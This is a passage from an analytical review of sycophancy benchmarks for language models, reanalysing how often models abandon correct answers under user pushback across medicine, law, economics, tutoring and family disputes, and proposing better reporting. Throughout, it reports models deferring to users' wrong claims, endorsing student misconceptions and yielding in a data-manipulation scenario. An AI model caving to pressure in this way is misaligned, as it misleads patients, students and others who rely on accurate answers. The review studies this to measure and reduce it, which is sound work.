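| Qilin-Med-VL | 30% | 98% | 69% |
| RadFM | 24% | 77% | 58% |
| MedDr | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 43% | 55% | 43% |
| Average of 12 general open models | 44% | 75% | 59% |

The second column counts every answer that matched the user's, including those the model would have given anyway. A review, *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026), describes these rates as reversals of correct answers. That can't be right for LLaVA-Med, which had only a third of the answers correct before the suggestion. The last column better measures the user's influence because it compares each model's answers with and without the suggestion. By that measure, the four medical models averaged 64% and the general open models 59%, a gap of only 5 points.

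The gap between LLaVA-Med and LLaVA is much larger, at 28 points. But Yuan and colleagues think the weakest medical models did badly mainly because they no longer followed instructions properly. If so, their high rates may reflect damage from poor medical training rather than deference to users.

This objection is only partly convincing. A model that produced irrelevant text should not match the user's answer 99% of the time. But a model that could no longer choose between options might repeat the diagnosis the user had suggested, and EchoBench would count this as sycophancy. The low accuracy of three of the medical models makes this plausible, since guessing would give between 20% and 50% depending on the number of options. The figures don't show whether a model is repeating the prompt or deferring to the user because it doesn't know what the image shows.

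More medical training did not produce more medical knowledge on this test. LLaVA-Med scored 10 points lower than LLaVA even without a suggestion. MedDr, which Yuan and colleagues say had better medical training data, was the most accurate of the four and chose the user's wrong answer less often than 10 of the 12 general open models. The comparison is therefore consistent with the view that weak knowledge leads to caving, and it shows that the amount of specialist training is a poor measure of knowledge.

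The evidence from text-only models is less clear. Mehda and colleagues describe BiasMedQA, which adds misleading framing to US medical licensing questions, such as a claim that other people favour a wrong answer. PMC-Llama 13B, the model with the most medical training, was the least accurate on the original questions but only moderately susceptible to the framing. Mehda and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge and resistance to manipulation are separate abilities. They may be right, but a model that answers few questions correctly to begin with can't lose much accuracy, so the drop could understate how easily it is swayed.

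EchoBench also covers 18 hospital departments, and comparing them comes closer to testing whether scarce training data matters. Models followed wrong suggestions more often in departments where they were less accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the user's wrong answer on 27% of neurosurgery questions and 93% of haematology questions. Yuan and colleagues take the link with accuracy as a sign that models are easier to sway where they know less.

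Some of that pattern would appear even if users had no influence. If a model spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options in a four-option question, it will match a given wrong answer by chance 7% of the time at 80% accuracy and 20% of the time at 40% accuracy. The departments' samples are also small, with 45 images for neurosurgery and 35 for haematology. GPT-4.1's gap is large enough that knowledge may well play a part, but we can't tell from these rates how large a part.

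Comparing types of medical image gives a more specific test. Models tended to follow wrong suggestions less often on CT and MRI scans than on images from endoscopy or colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because CT and MRI are better represented in the training data. They did not count training images, though, and X-rays don't fit their explanation well. Mehda and colleagues note that most training of medical image models relies on collections of chest X-rays, yet GPT-4.1 chose the user's wrong answer on 73% of X-rays, compared with 53% of CT scans and 39% of MRI scans. OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4.1 was trained on, so X-rays could be scarcer in its data than in public collections. They could also be harder to interpret.

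## Whether uncertainty explains the differences between domains

In MUSE, the difference in caving rates between fields barely shrinks when we look only at questions the models were certain about. If models caved more in some fields because they were less certain there, most of that difference should disappear. The table averages the caving rates of the seven models that Guo and colleagues tested.

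| Subject | All questions | Certain questions | Uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |

Models gave up diagnoses more often than economics answers, by 18.7 percentage points on all questions and by 18.9 on questions they were certain about. Guo and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it follows from their figures. For each model separately, leaving out the uncertain questions never changes the gap by much more than a point. Models were most often uncertain about business, but they caved less often there than on either medical set.

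On uncertain questions, the gap between diagnosis and economics is 2 points. It grows to about 7 points without Llama, whose very high economics rate comes from only a few dozen questions.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Models can cave more in a field because they are uncertain on more of its questions, or because they cave more there even when they are equally certain. GPT-5.4 caved on 20.4% of business questions and 7.1% of economics questions. Its rates imply that it was uncertain on about 41% of the business questions and 10% of the economics questions.

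Suppose GPT-5.4 had kept its economics caving rates, which were 5.5% on certain questions and 21.9% on uncertain ones, but had been uncertain as often as it was in business. Its overall rate on economics would have been

0.59 × 5.5 + 0.41 × 21.9 ≈ 12.2%

The larger share of uncertain questions therefore explains about 5 points of the gap, the rise from 7.1% to 12.2%. The other 8 points, from 12.2% to 20.4%, arise because GPT-5.4 caved more on business questions at both levels of certainty, giving up 13.9% of its certain business answers and 29.9% of its uncertain ones. Giving business the economics mix of questions instead produces nearly the same split.

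These numbers are approximate because the shares come from small differences between rounded percentages, and only about 30 of the 300 economics questions were uncertain. One more abandoned answer among those 30 would move about a point from one part of the gap to the other. Guo and colleagues also put the uncertain share for business at nearly half. If it were 50%, the mix of questions would explain between 6 and 7 points of the gap.

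The same calculation can compare diagnosis with economics for every model except Granite, whose two caving rates on diagnosis were too close together to calculate a share of uncertain questions. The figures in the table are averages of the calculation done in both directions, with decimals included only so that the rows add up.

| Model | Gap in points | From more uncertain questions | From more caving at the same certainty |
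|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 23.4 | 4.6 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.6 | 0.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.6 | 3.5 | 26.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 2.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 7.9 |

Models are uncertain on more of the medical questions, which accounts for about 30% of the gap for Olmo, the model with the smallest gap, and about a fifth or less for the other five models. If MUSE's two groups measured certainty well, this would be strong evidence that something other than uncertainty makes models cave more on medical questions.

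Much of the gap between diagnosis and economics could come from how the two benchmarks' questions were written rather than from medicine itself. Both medical sets come from MedXpertQA, and economics and business come from MMLU-Pro. On questions the models were certain about, the two subjects within each benchmark differ by 4.5 and 6.1 points, while the benchmarks differ by an average of 13.6.

### How firm the certain answers are

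Even among answers a model is certain of, it may hold some more firmly than others. Entropy doesn't show whether the model favours an answer by a moderate margin or a large one. If margins tend to be thinner on medical questions, weak knowledge could explain much of the gap that remains among questions the model is certain about. MUSE doesn't measure margins, so it can't rule this out.

MUSE's design strengthens the reply. Guo and colleagues describe measuring certainty with all ten options, but only three of the nine wrong ones appear at the start of the pushback test. If a model always chose the same wrong option out of ten, that option had a one-in-three chance of being among those three. When it was missing, the model had to pick an answer it had never chosen, yet it was still counted as certain on that question.

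A hypothetical case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model gives up 10% of its certain answers, the average for economics, when its favourite option is available from the start. When the favourite is missing, suppose the model switches to it if the user suggests it, and otherwise is equally likely to choose its first answer or the new option. It would then switch in about 58% of the cases where the favourite is missing. To reach the 29% average for diagnosis, it would have to be consistently wrong on about 60% of its certain diagnosis questions.

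An error rate of 60% is high, but possible on expert-level questions with ten options. Assuming an even choice probably overestimates how often models change their answers, because they tend to keep an earlier answer when it is visible to them. Guo and colleagues also plot entropies for the narrower sets of options, and the problem would be smaller if they used those to sort the questions.

Guo and colleagues' test of plausible suggestions is some evidence that consistent errors matter. Models more often gave up answers they were certain of when the user suggested the top-ranked wrong option. On a question where the model is certain, a wrong option can rank above the others only if the model chose it every time, so most of the extra switches were probably returns to a consistent error. These rates were read from fitted curves, so some of the increase could also come from questions where the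 models were uncertain.

The comparison at equal certainty is only partial evidence against the uncertainty explanation. It shows that the number of questions with high measured uncertainty explains little of the gap between domains in MUSE, but weak knowledge that the entropy measure misses could explain more.

### Thirteen subjects and 22 models

*PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) compared a wider range of fields, using 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Each of 22 models answered every question twice, once without any added claim and once with a supposed expert's claim that a particular wrong option was correct. The claim came with the question, so the model had no earlier answer in the conversation to abandon. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model chose that wrong option when the claim was present.

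The paper highlights a follow rate of 94% in international law, despite 85% accuracy without the claim, compared with 43% in elementary mathematics. It concludes that models are "most compliant where they are least certain", but both follow rates are for GPT-4 alone. GPT-5 followed the claim on 5% of the international law questions and none of the elementary mathematics ones.

The paper's discussion presents similar figures, with five subjects above 85%, as averages over all the models. That can't be right, because the 22 models' overall follow rates average only about 38%. None of the paper's tables links the 85% accuracy to a particular model either.

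The international law example also fits the conclusion badly. GPT-4 answered 72% of all questions correctly when the prompt contained no claim. If it was the model with 85% accuracy in international law, it followed the claim unusually often in one of its stronger subjects. The global facts questions fit better, with reported accuracy of about 57% and a follow rate of 98%. However, Çelebi and colleagues don't report how confident the models were in each subject before seeing the claim, so they haven't tested their statement about certainty.

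The table shows follow rates for the five models whose results they break down by subject.

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 9% | 15% | 22% | 98% | 100% |
| Professional law | 8% | 13% | 19% | 93% | 95% |
| International law | 5% | 12% | 18% | 94% | 98% |
| Professional medicine | 4% | 9% | 14% | 76% | 84% |
| College medicine | 2% | 8% | 13% | 68% | 92% |
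| Elementary mathematics | 0% | 6% | 9% | 43% | 97% |
| All 13 subjects | 4% | 10% | 16% | 80% | 94% |

All five models followed the claim most often on global facts, which requires no professional training. Each model's rates were above its own average in both law subjects but generally below it in medicine, although GPT-5's rate in professional medicine was a fraction of a point above its average. Specialist fields therefore didn't show a consistent pattern. The model also mattered far more than the subject, since GPT-4 followed the claim more often in elementary mathematics than GPT-4.1 did in any subject.

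The newer models' differences between subjects are based on very few answers. Most subjects had about 100 questions, so GPT-5's rates for global facts and professional medicine differ by only five answers. Many of the answers counted as following a claim may have nothing to do with it, because the models often chose the same wrong option without the claim. This was true of 35 of the 47 claims GPT-5 followed across all subjects and 83 of the 133 that GPT-4.1 followed, so these models' follow rates mostly reflect questions they already got wrong.

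Çelebi and colleagues' counts provide a better test if we leave out these coincidences and treat a wrong answer as a sign of weak knowledge. GPT-4 switched to the option in the claim on 93% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 74% of those it had got right. The rates were 23% and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 8% and 0.6% for GPT-5. All 22 models switched more often when their original answer was wrong, although the difference was negligible for the smallest Qwen model. For some models, the counts don't exactly match the reported accuracy, but the discrepancies are too small to affect this pattern.

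This supports the view that, on questions of fact, models give in to users more where they know less. It doesn't show that weak knowledge causes the differences between subjects. Showing that would require the same counts for each subject separately.

### Mathematics and medicine

How researchers count changed answers can by itself create a difference between fields. *SycEval*, by Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025), challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. According to Çelebi and colleagues' summary, models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise *SycEval* for counting every change as sycophancy, including justified ones.

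Suppose that, when users challenge its answers, a model gives up 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones in both mathematics and medicine. If it gets 80 of 100 mathematics questions right, it will change 8 + 12 = 20 answers. If it gets only 50 of 100 medical questions right, it will change 5 + 30 = 35. In this invented example, the model changes more answers in medicine even though it responds to rebuttals in the same way in both fields. If the wrong answers it changed became right, it would also correct more mistakes in medicine. We therefore can't tell from a total that mixes harmful and corrective flips in which field a model is more sycophantic.

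### Opposite results within medicine

A single caving rate for medicine can also be misleading. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two kinds of medical question. The models had to diagnose 897 clinical cases in their own words and answer 1,000 biomedical research questions with yes, no or maybe, each based on a study's abstract. A second language model then played a user who objected four times, first with mild confusion, then with a restated doubt, a personal anecdote and finally open scepticism.

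The table shows how often seven of the ten models kept their original answer through all four objections.

| Model | Diagnosis | Yes, no or maybe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 14% |

The difference between the two medical tasks is 73 points for o3-mini, far more than the difference between any two subjects in MUSE. Eight models changed their answers more easily on the questions with fixed answers (yes, no or maybe), although the paper's abstract reports that all of them did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about equally steady on both tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was steadier on the fixed-answer questions.

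Kim and colleagues describe the diagnostic cases as more ambiguous than the questions about research abstracts. If ambiguity made models unsure and being unsure made them cave, the diagnoses should have been easier to overturn. But the researchers didn't measure how certain the models were on either task. Research abstracts can also leave room for doubt, and the models' initial accuracy on the questions about them ranged from 40% to 75%.

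The definition of a flip may explain much of the difference. The judge model counted a diagnosis as flipped when the new reply contradicted or opposed the original, but for the research questions it counted any switch between yes, no and maybe. A model that became less sure of a diagnosis could therefore keep it and add a caveat without flipping, while a move from "yes" to "maybe" on a research question counted as a flip. Kim and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and then keep that answer.

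That tendency might also explain a result that seems to contradict PARROT. On the yes, no or maybe questions, GPT-5 gave up 88% of its right answers but only 68% of its wrong ones, and GPT-4.1 gave up 97.5% of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model more likely to keep its right answers than its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that models defend wrong answers more confidently. But "maybe" is easy to maintain when a user expresses doubt, so if many of the wrong answers were "maybe", models would keep them more often even without being confident in them.

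### Introductory facts and family disputes

Models can also cave more in some subjects than in others when they probably know the material. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in six subjects. A simulated student stated a common introductory-level misconception. After the tutor replied, the student pressed for agreement by bringing in an advanced context where the misconception might seem true, citing class notes, or asking the tutor not to say it was wrong.

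The tutors endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of their second replies. The rate was 17.5% in chemistry, 16.9% in economics and 10.4% in biology. Economics had the second-highest rate of the six subjects here but the lowest in MUSE. A fixed ranking of fields by how well models know them doesn't easily explain both results, although the two studies used different models, questions and kinds of pressure.

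The order of subjects also depended on what the student said. When the student brought in an advanced context, Claude endorsed misconceptions in 30.2% of chemistry conversations and 26.2% of mathematics ones. In economics, GPT-5.2 endorsed misconceptions in only 4.8% of conversations when the student brought in an advanced context, but in 28.6% when the student asked for reassurance. Neither tutor was uniformly weak in a subject, though we might expect it to be if it simply lacked the relevant knowledge.

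The evidence for these differences is fairly weak. The test set contains only 42 misconceptions per subject, each repeated in nine versions of the conversation, and a few misconceptions produced a large share of the failures. The scoring is also uncertain. GPT-5.2 and Claude judged every reply, and the two researchers settled the 530 cases where the judges disagreed, labelling 520 of them as sycophancy. They also reviewed 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and found 10 failures that both judges had missed. If the judges missed failures at that rate throughout, the overall failure rate would be about 23% instead of 14%. The missed cases could easily change the gap between chemistry and biology.

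FIGS covers subjects where missing facts are even less likely to be the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user hold ten-turn conversations with eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one scenario, a worried employee wants help to justify manipulating product test data. The score covers caving to insistence, unfair treatment of evidence and excessive praise. The models failed most often in conversations about family, friends and social life, and least often in science and technology.

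Most family disputes can be understood without professional training, and training a model on more text would seldom settle them. The user's account is often the only evidence of what a relative did, so a model may have good reason to be unsure. But the judge in FIGS penalises a model for changing its position only when the user has given no adequate reason, so taking the user's account seriously isn't enough to count as a failure.

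When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. The instruction taught the models no facts, so these drops suggest that most of the failures came from how the models used what they knew. With the instruction, the models also more often ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings.

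The way the researchers chose scenarios may exaggerate differences between subjects. They wrote two candidates for each combination of subject, rule and severity, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at least one, they kept one it had failed. If that model failed 50% of the candidates in one subject and 20% in another, it would fail 75% and 36% of the scenarios they kept, and the gap would grow from 30 percentage points to 39. The effect on other models would probably be smaller, because they don't fail all the same scenarios.

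### Other explanations for the differences

The PARROT results do not fit well with Çelebi and colleagues' suggestion that models may defer more in medicine and law because a claim from a physician or lawyer carries more authority. They wrote a different claim for each subject. The medical questions came with a physician's opinion, the legal ones with a practising attorney's, and the abstract algebra ones with that of a professor with 15 years of research experience. For global facts, the supposed expert was only someone who had researched the topic extensively. All five models in the table followed that person most often, and in most cases they followed the physician less than average.

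Professional titles therefore can't explain PARROT's overall pattern, though they may still have raised the rates in law. Nor can they explain the gap between medicine and economics in MUSE's main runs, because the user made the same neutral suggestion in every subject. Separating the effect of titles from that of subjects would require testing each subject's questions with several different claims of authority, including one used in every subject.

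The format of the questions can make a large difference, as the two medical tasks show, but its effect isn't consistent between models. Çelebi and colleagues added 100 open-ended questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, to the MLSys conference version of PARROT. GPT-5's follow rate was 14% on these questions, compared with 4% on the multiple-choice ones, and GPT-4.1's was 27%, compared with 10%. GPT-4's was lower on the open-ended questions, at 63% compared with 80%. GPT-5's accuracy also fell from 92% to 58%, so the harder material may explain the rise in its follow rate better than the format does.

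An answer that can be checked should be easier to defend, but only if the model is able to check it and does so. This fits the low follow rates in elementary mathematics, where PARROT's prompt let the models explain their answers. But GPT-4 followed the claim on 86% of abstract algebra questions and 89% of college mathematics questions, both above its average. In the tutoring study, the failure rate in mathematics was close to the average for all six subjects.

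This explanation overlaps with the uncertainty one, because a model that can redo a calculation should also be more certain of the result. MUSE made models answer with a single letter, which may have removed much of the advantage of being able to recalculate, and so raised both uncertainty and caving in business.

Fields may also differ in how convincing their wrong answers are. The tutoring results fit this well, since a chemistry statement that is wrong at one level of explanation can be reasonable at another. PARROT has an example from abstract algebra, a question about whether every ring (a structure with addition and multiplication) has a multiplicative identity (an element that works like the number 1). GPT-4 first answered no, then gave way to a mathematics professor and said that advanced texts define rings to have one.

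Çelebi and colleagues call this an invented justification for an answer GPT-4 knew was wrong. But mathematicians use both definitions, and many textbooks require an identity, so the professor's claim was more plausible than most wrong answers in arithmetic. GPT-4 still deferred too readily, since the professor had given no reason. If a subject had many such questions, even a model that had learned it well would have thinner margins there, and so could show the pattern the uncertainty explanation predicts.

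## Whether benchmarks of well-known facts understate specialist sycophancy

A benchmark's caving score averages the model's caving rates at different levels of certainty, weighted by the share of questions at each level. A benchmark with few questions the model is unsure about can therefore give it a lower score than a specialist test with many, even if the model caves at the same rate at each level of certainty in both.

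Claude Sonnet 5's results in SycoLens show how far an average can be from the rates behind it. Huang and Zhang found that a fairly confident user moved its moral verdicts by 25.5 percentage points overall. The shift was 17.5 points on accounts it was certain about and 91.7 on the ten nearest its decision boundary. Those ten contribute only about 4 of the 25.5 points because they are a small share of the 240 accounts. Sonnet was certain about roughly 210, so its verdicts on the remaining 20 or so must have moved by nearly 80 points on average.

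If another test had half its accounts in the certain group, a quarter near the boundary and a quarter in between, Sonnet would score about 51 points at the same three rates, twice as high as before. The example involves moral judgements, so it shows only how the arithmetic works. A general benchmark would understate specialist caving in this way only if it contained fewer uncertain questions than specialist work does, and if the model caved at similar rates in both when equally certain.

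### What general sycophancy tests contain

Some of the best-known general tests don't ask about facts. Ethan Perez and colleagues released one in 2023 that describes a user with a stated opinion and then asks a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Its questions come from a survey of philosophers, a survey of language technology researchers, and a quiz about American political types, according to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, uses requests for personal advice. A judge model checks whether each reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise.

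*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses both tests, along with SycEval, to track sycophancy through training. Unlike the other two, SycEval has questions with right answers, but they cover mathematics and medical advice. That makes it partly a specialist test, so none of the three is a benchmark of well-known facts.

Tests of general knowledge come closer, though they can also contain many facts that models don't know. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) used about 42,000 questions from two collections of short factual questions and a set of science exam questions. It graded difficulty by how many of three models answered correctly, and included the questions that all three got wrong. When users gave no opinion, the 14 models tested averaged only about 57% accuracy.

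Seo and colleagues removed questions that needed several steps of reasoning or had no single definite answer. Specialists face many questions of both kinds, so a test like this could include obscure facts but still have too few questions on which a model's answers vary.

As models improve, a benchmark can also end up with fewer questions that they are unsure about. In PARROT, the multiple-choice test by Çelebi and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 72% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained no false claim, and GPT-5 answered 92% correctly, so far fewer of the same questions tested GPT-5 on something it didn't know. The same will happen to a specialist benchmark unless its developers add harder cases.

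### Keeping only questions the model gets right

Researchers often remove poorly known questions because a model that agrees with a false claim about something it has never learned may not know the claim is false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives this reason for keeping only facts where a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepts the true version and rejects the false one. Larger models probably know most of these facts well.

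De Marez and colleagues filtered their questions for the same reason. They kept questions that the model answered correctly in at least one of 20 free attempts. This filter is lenient, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of answering correctly would pass it 88% of the time. Even so, the model answered the median retained question correctly in 19 attempts, and 42% of the questions in all 20. It answered about a quarter correctly in fewer than 10 attempts.

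Counting only the questions a model first answered correctly should usually lower its caving score. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model was less sycophantic when its original answer was correct, and that its sycophancy depended strongly on its confidence.

In PARROT, GPT-4 switched on about 78% of the questions where its original answer didn't already match the claim. Counting only the questions it originally answered correctly lowers this to about 74%. If GPT-4 had the same tendencies but only 40% of its original answers were right, this filter would have lowered the rate by about 10 points instead of 4, so the filter matters more in fields where models make more mistakes.

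The filter can also make fields look more alike than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reliably answers 70 of 100 general questions, is right half the time on 20 and is always wrong on 10. On 100 specialist questions, the numbers are 40, 30 and 30. It therefore knows the answers poorly for 30% of the general questions and 60% of the specialist ones. If researchers ask each question once and keep only those the model gets right, the poorly known share falls to 10 out of 80 in the general test, or 12.5%, and to 15 out of 55 in the specialist one, or 27%. The gap between the tests shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 15.

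A specialist study can understate caving in its own field for the same reason. For example, Ping and colleagues' rates for health questions exclude cases where the model starts with a wrong answer.

Guo and colleagues chose not to filter on correctness in MUSE because a model in use has no correct answer to compare with its own. They argue that existing tests overestimate sycophancy, which seems to contradict the claim that general benchmarks understate it. Qwen 2.5 gave up 52.3% of its diagnoses overall and 48.9% of those made with certainty, and Guo and colleagues regard only the lower figure as pure sycophancy.

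A score that covers only facts the model knows well can be a fair measure for someone studying the effects of training, who may want to exclude caving that comes from ignorance. The same score can be too low for a hospital, which needs to know how often the model will drop its answer on the hospital's own cases, including those the model knows poorly.

### Predicting the caving rate in another field

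If two tests differed only in the share of questions the models were certain about, we could correct for the difference by taking the caving rates for certain and uncertain models from one test and weighting them by the shares of such questions in the other. Guo and colleagues don't try this, but their figures make it possible. MUSE has no set of general facts, so we have to use economics instead, the subject where the models were most often certain. Economics is still a professional subject, though.

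Llama 3.3 70B gave up 7.0% of its certain economics answers and 77.2% of its uncertain ones. Its diagnosis results imply that it was uncertain on about 9.4% of those questions. The predicted caving rate for diagnosis is therefore

0.906 × 7.0 + 0.094 × 77.2 ≈ 13.6%

This prediction is a little closer than the unadjusted economics score of 9.9%, but Llama actually gave up 27.1% of its diagnoses. Even if Llama had given up every uncertain diagnosis, the prediction would have risen only to 15.7%. The prediction is too low because Llama gave up 24.9% of the diagnoses it was certain about, more than three times the rate for economics answers it was certain about.

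Llama is only one model, and its uncertain economics rate comes from a few dozen questions. The table shows the same calculation for the other models that have the necessary figures. It also shows predictions of their rates on business questions, based on their economics rates.

| Model | Economics score | Business, predicted | Business, observed | Diagnosis, predicted | Diagnosis, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
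| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.9% | 12% | 13.3% | 14% | 27.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 19.8% | 30% | 29.3% | 26% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4% | 14% | 14.5% | 13% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.7% | 28% | 44.3% | 28% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 12% | 20.4% | 11% | 17.1% |

For Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the predictions for business are within about a point of the observed rates. Mistral's prediction is the most impressive because its score rises by half from economics to business, and the larger share of uncertain questions accounts for nearly all of that increase. But the business predictions for Qwen and GPT-5.4 are much too low, and the diagnosis predictions are too low for every model, by 6 to 28 points.

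The economics scores understate how much models cave on diagnosis, as the claim implies, but mostly because models also gave up more of the diagnoses that MUSE counted as certain.

A hospital could measure how uncertain a model is about its cases by asking each question many times. Even then, it would need caving rates from questions similar to its own, rather than from a general benchmark, to predict how often the model would cave.

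### When a general test overstates the problem

A general score can also overstate sycophancy in a specialist field, especially if the score comes from opinion questions. In the test by Perez and colleagues, the score is the share of answers that match the user's stated view. On questions with two options, a model that chose at random would score 50% without being influenced by the user at all. Huang and Zhang note that Perez and colleagues report no baseline for how often the model's answers would match the user's view without the user's biography.

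The models in FIGS failed more often in conversations about family and social life than in those about science and technology, so a score based mainly on personal advice would probably exaggerate how often they defer on technical questions.

Seo and colleagues found that user opinions had more influence on topics centred on particular people, works or events, such as biography, the arts and sport. A general-knowledge quiz with many such questions could therefore produce more caving than a specialist test in science. This may be because models know many of these names and dates poorly, which would fit the view that models cave more where they know less, but these are gaps in general knowledge rather than professional expertise.

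The direction of the error can differ between models. Huang and Zhang compared moral accounts with arithmetic problems, using the same wording from a fairly confident user for both. Near its boundary, GPT-5 mini moved by 65 points on the moral accounts but only about 4 on arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points across all the moral accounts and by more than 60 on arithmetic. A buyer who relied on the moral test to choose a model for checking calculations would overestimate how far GPT-5 mini would move and underestimate how far Haiku would.

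GPT-5 mini was close to its boundary in both tasks, so adjusting for certainty would not have corrected that mistake. Results from other tests also correlate weakly with each other. Çelebi and colleagues report correlations below 0.3 between the parts of Syco-bench, which test behaviours such as taking sides and mirroring the user. A model's score on one kind of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about another kind, even before accounting for differences between fields.

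### Differences in wording

Two benchmarks can give different scores because their pushback is worded differently. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that differences in wording had distorted one of SycEval's main results. In SycEval, the user objects either before or after the model answers, with four strengths of objection, from a bare challenge to one with a made-up citation. Fanous and colleagues, who created SycEval, reported that models caved more often on mathematics questions when the objection came before the answer (61.75% compared with 56.52%), and attributed the difference to timing.

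Gupta and colleagues also noticed that, at the two weakest strengths, the early objection named a specific answer while the later one only told the model that it was wrong. They therefore added a version of the later objection that named an answer, and tested it on three open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using both multiple-choice and free-form questions.

Naming an answer increased the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to nearly 50 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, models caved less to the early objection in three of the five comparisons, reversing the effect of timing. Most of the other evidence points to naming as the cause. On free-form questions, for example, the effect on Llama 3.1 8B was close to 50 points where SycEval's later objection had named no answer, and only a few points where it already named one.

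The position of a formatting instruction also affected how often models caved. SycEval's objections end with an instruction to answer concisely, so that replies are easier to grade. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction into the original question, Llama caved 5.1 points less often on free-form questions, while Qwen3-4B's rate hardly changed. In a multiple-choice test with a similar instruction, the move increased caving by 19 points in one Qwen model and reduced it by 8 in another. That test had only 36 shared questions, and the wording of the instruction also changed slightly, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

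Huang and Zhang found that wording also matters greatly for frontier models, which Gupta and colleagues didn't test. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's moral verdicts by 25.5 points, while a mild dispute, saying that its answer didn't seem right, moved them by only 4.0. Haiku 4.5's verdicts moved more after the mild dispute (21.7 points) than after the opinion (13.1). Across ten models, rankings by how far opinions moved verdicts had almost no relation to rankings by how far disputes did.

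Specialist tests often have the user claim a professional title, which general tests usually omit. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, a user's claim to be an expert changed accuracy by at most 2 points compared with a user who claimed no relevant expertise. Presenting the wrong answer as something "we think" cut accuracy by 29 points compared with giving no opinion. Guo and colleagues found that models deferred more to a physician or a panel of economists, but in that study the suggestion was attributed to someone other than the user. That may matter, since attributing the wrong answer to an outside expert also had a sizeable effect in Seo and colleagues' experiment.

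These wording effects are often as large as the 18.7-point gap between diagnosis and economics in MUSE, which used the same wording for both. If the user only asks whether the model is sure in a general benchmark, but proposes a specific disease in a medical one, the model could cave much more often in the medical one even if it knows both subjects equally well.

### What a score must report

A sycophancy score is much more useful in a specialist field if researchers report the caving rate and the number of questions at each level of the model's certainty. A hospital whose cases are harder than the benchmark's could then give more weight to the rates for questions the model is unsure about. The rates should come from questions in the same field, because rates from economics failed to predict caving on diagnosis. Reporting how many of the model's consistent answers were wrong would also help,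 since those questions otherwise count as ones it knows.

The score also needs a matched control in which the user applies no pressure. On the hardest arithmetic problems in SycoLens, Haiku changed up to 26% of its answers in that control, while Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1%. A flip rate without the control would count these changes as caving to the user. This error is likely to be larger in fields where a model is often unsure.

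Researchers also need to report harmful flips (right to wrong) and corrective flips (wrong to right) separately, because a combined score rises with the number of mistakes a model can correct. The two rates can differ widely. When the user named an answer in Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-3B replaced 43.5% of its right answers with the user's wrong ones and 77.8% of its wrong answers with the user's right ones.

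A combined score can also hide an improvement. When Gupta and colleagues moved SycEval's formatting instruction, Llama's harmful flips fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, but its corrective flips hardly changed, so the combined score fell by only 5.1 points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* avoids this problem by counting only harmful flips from SycEval, since changing a wrong answer to a right one isn't clearly a failure. Harmful flips are enough to measure the damage users can do, but a specialist also needs to know how readily the model accepts corrections.

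Separating the two kinds of flip requires reliable grading, which may be harder in some fields. In the tutoring study by Kasneci and Kasneci, the two judge models disagreed on 15.2% of replies in economics but only 8.6% in biology and computer science. Differences of a few points between fields could therefore come from the grading. Physicians or lawyers could check a sample of replies in their own fields to see how far to trust the judges there.
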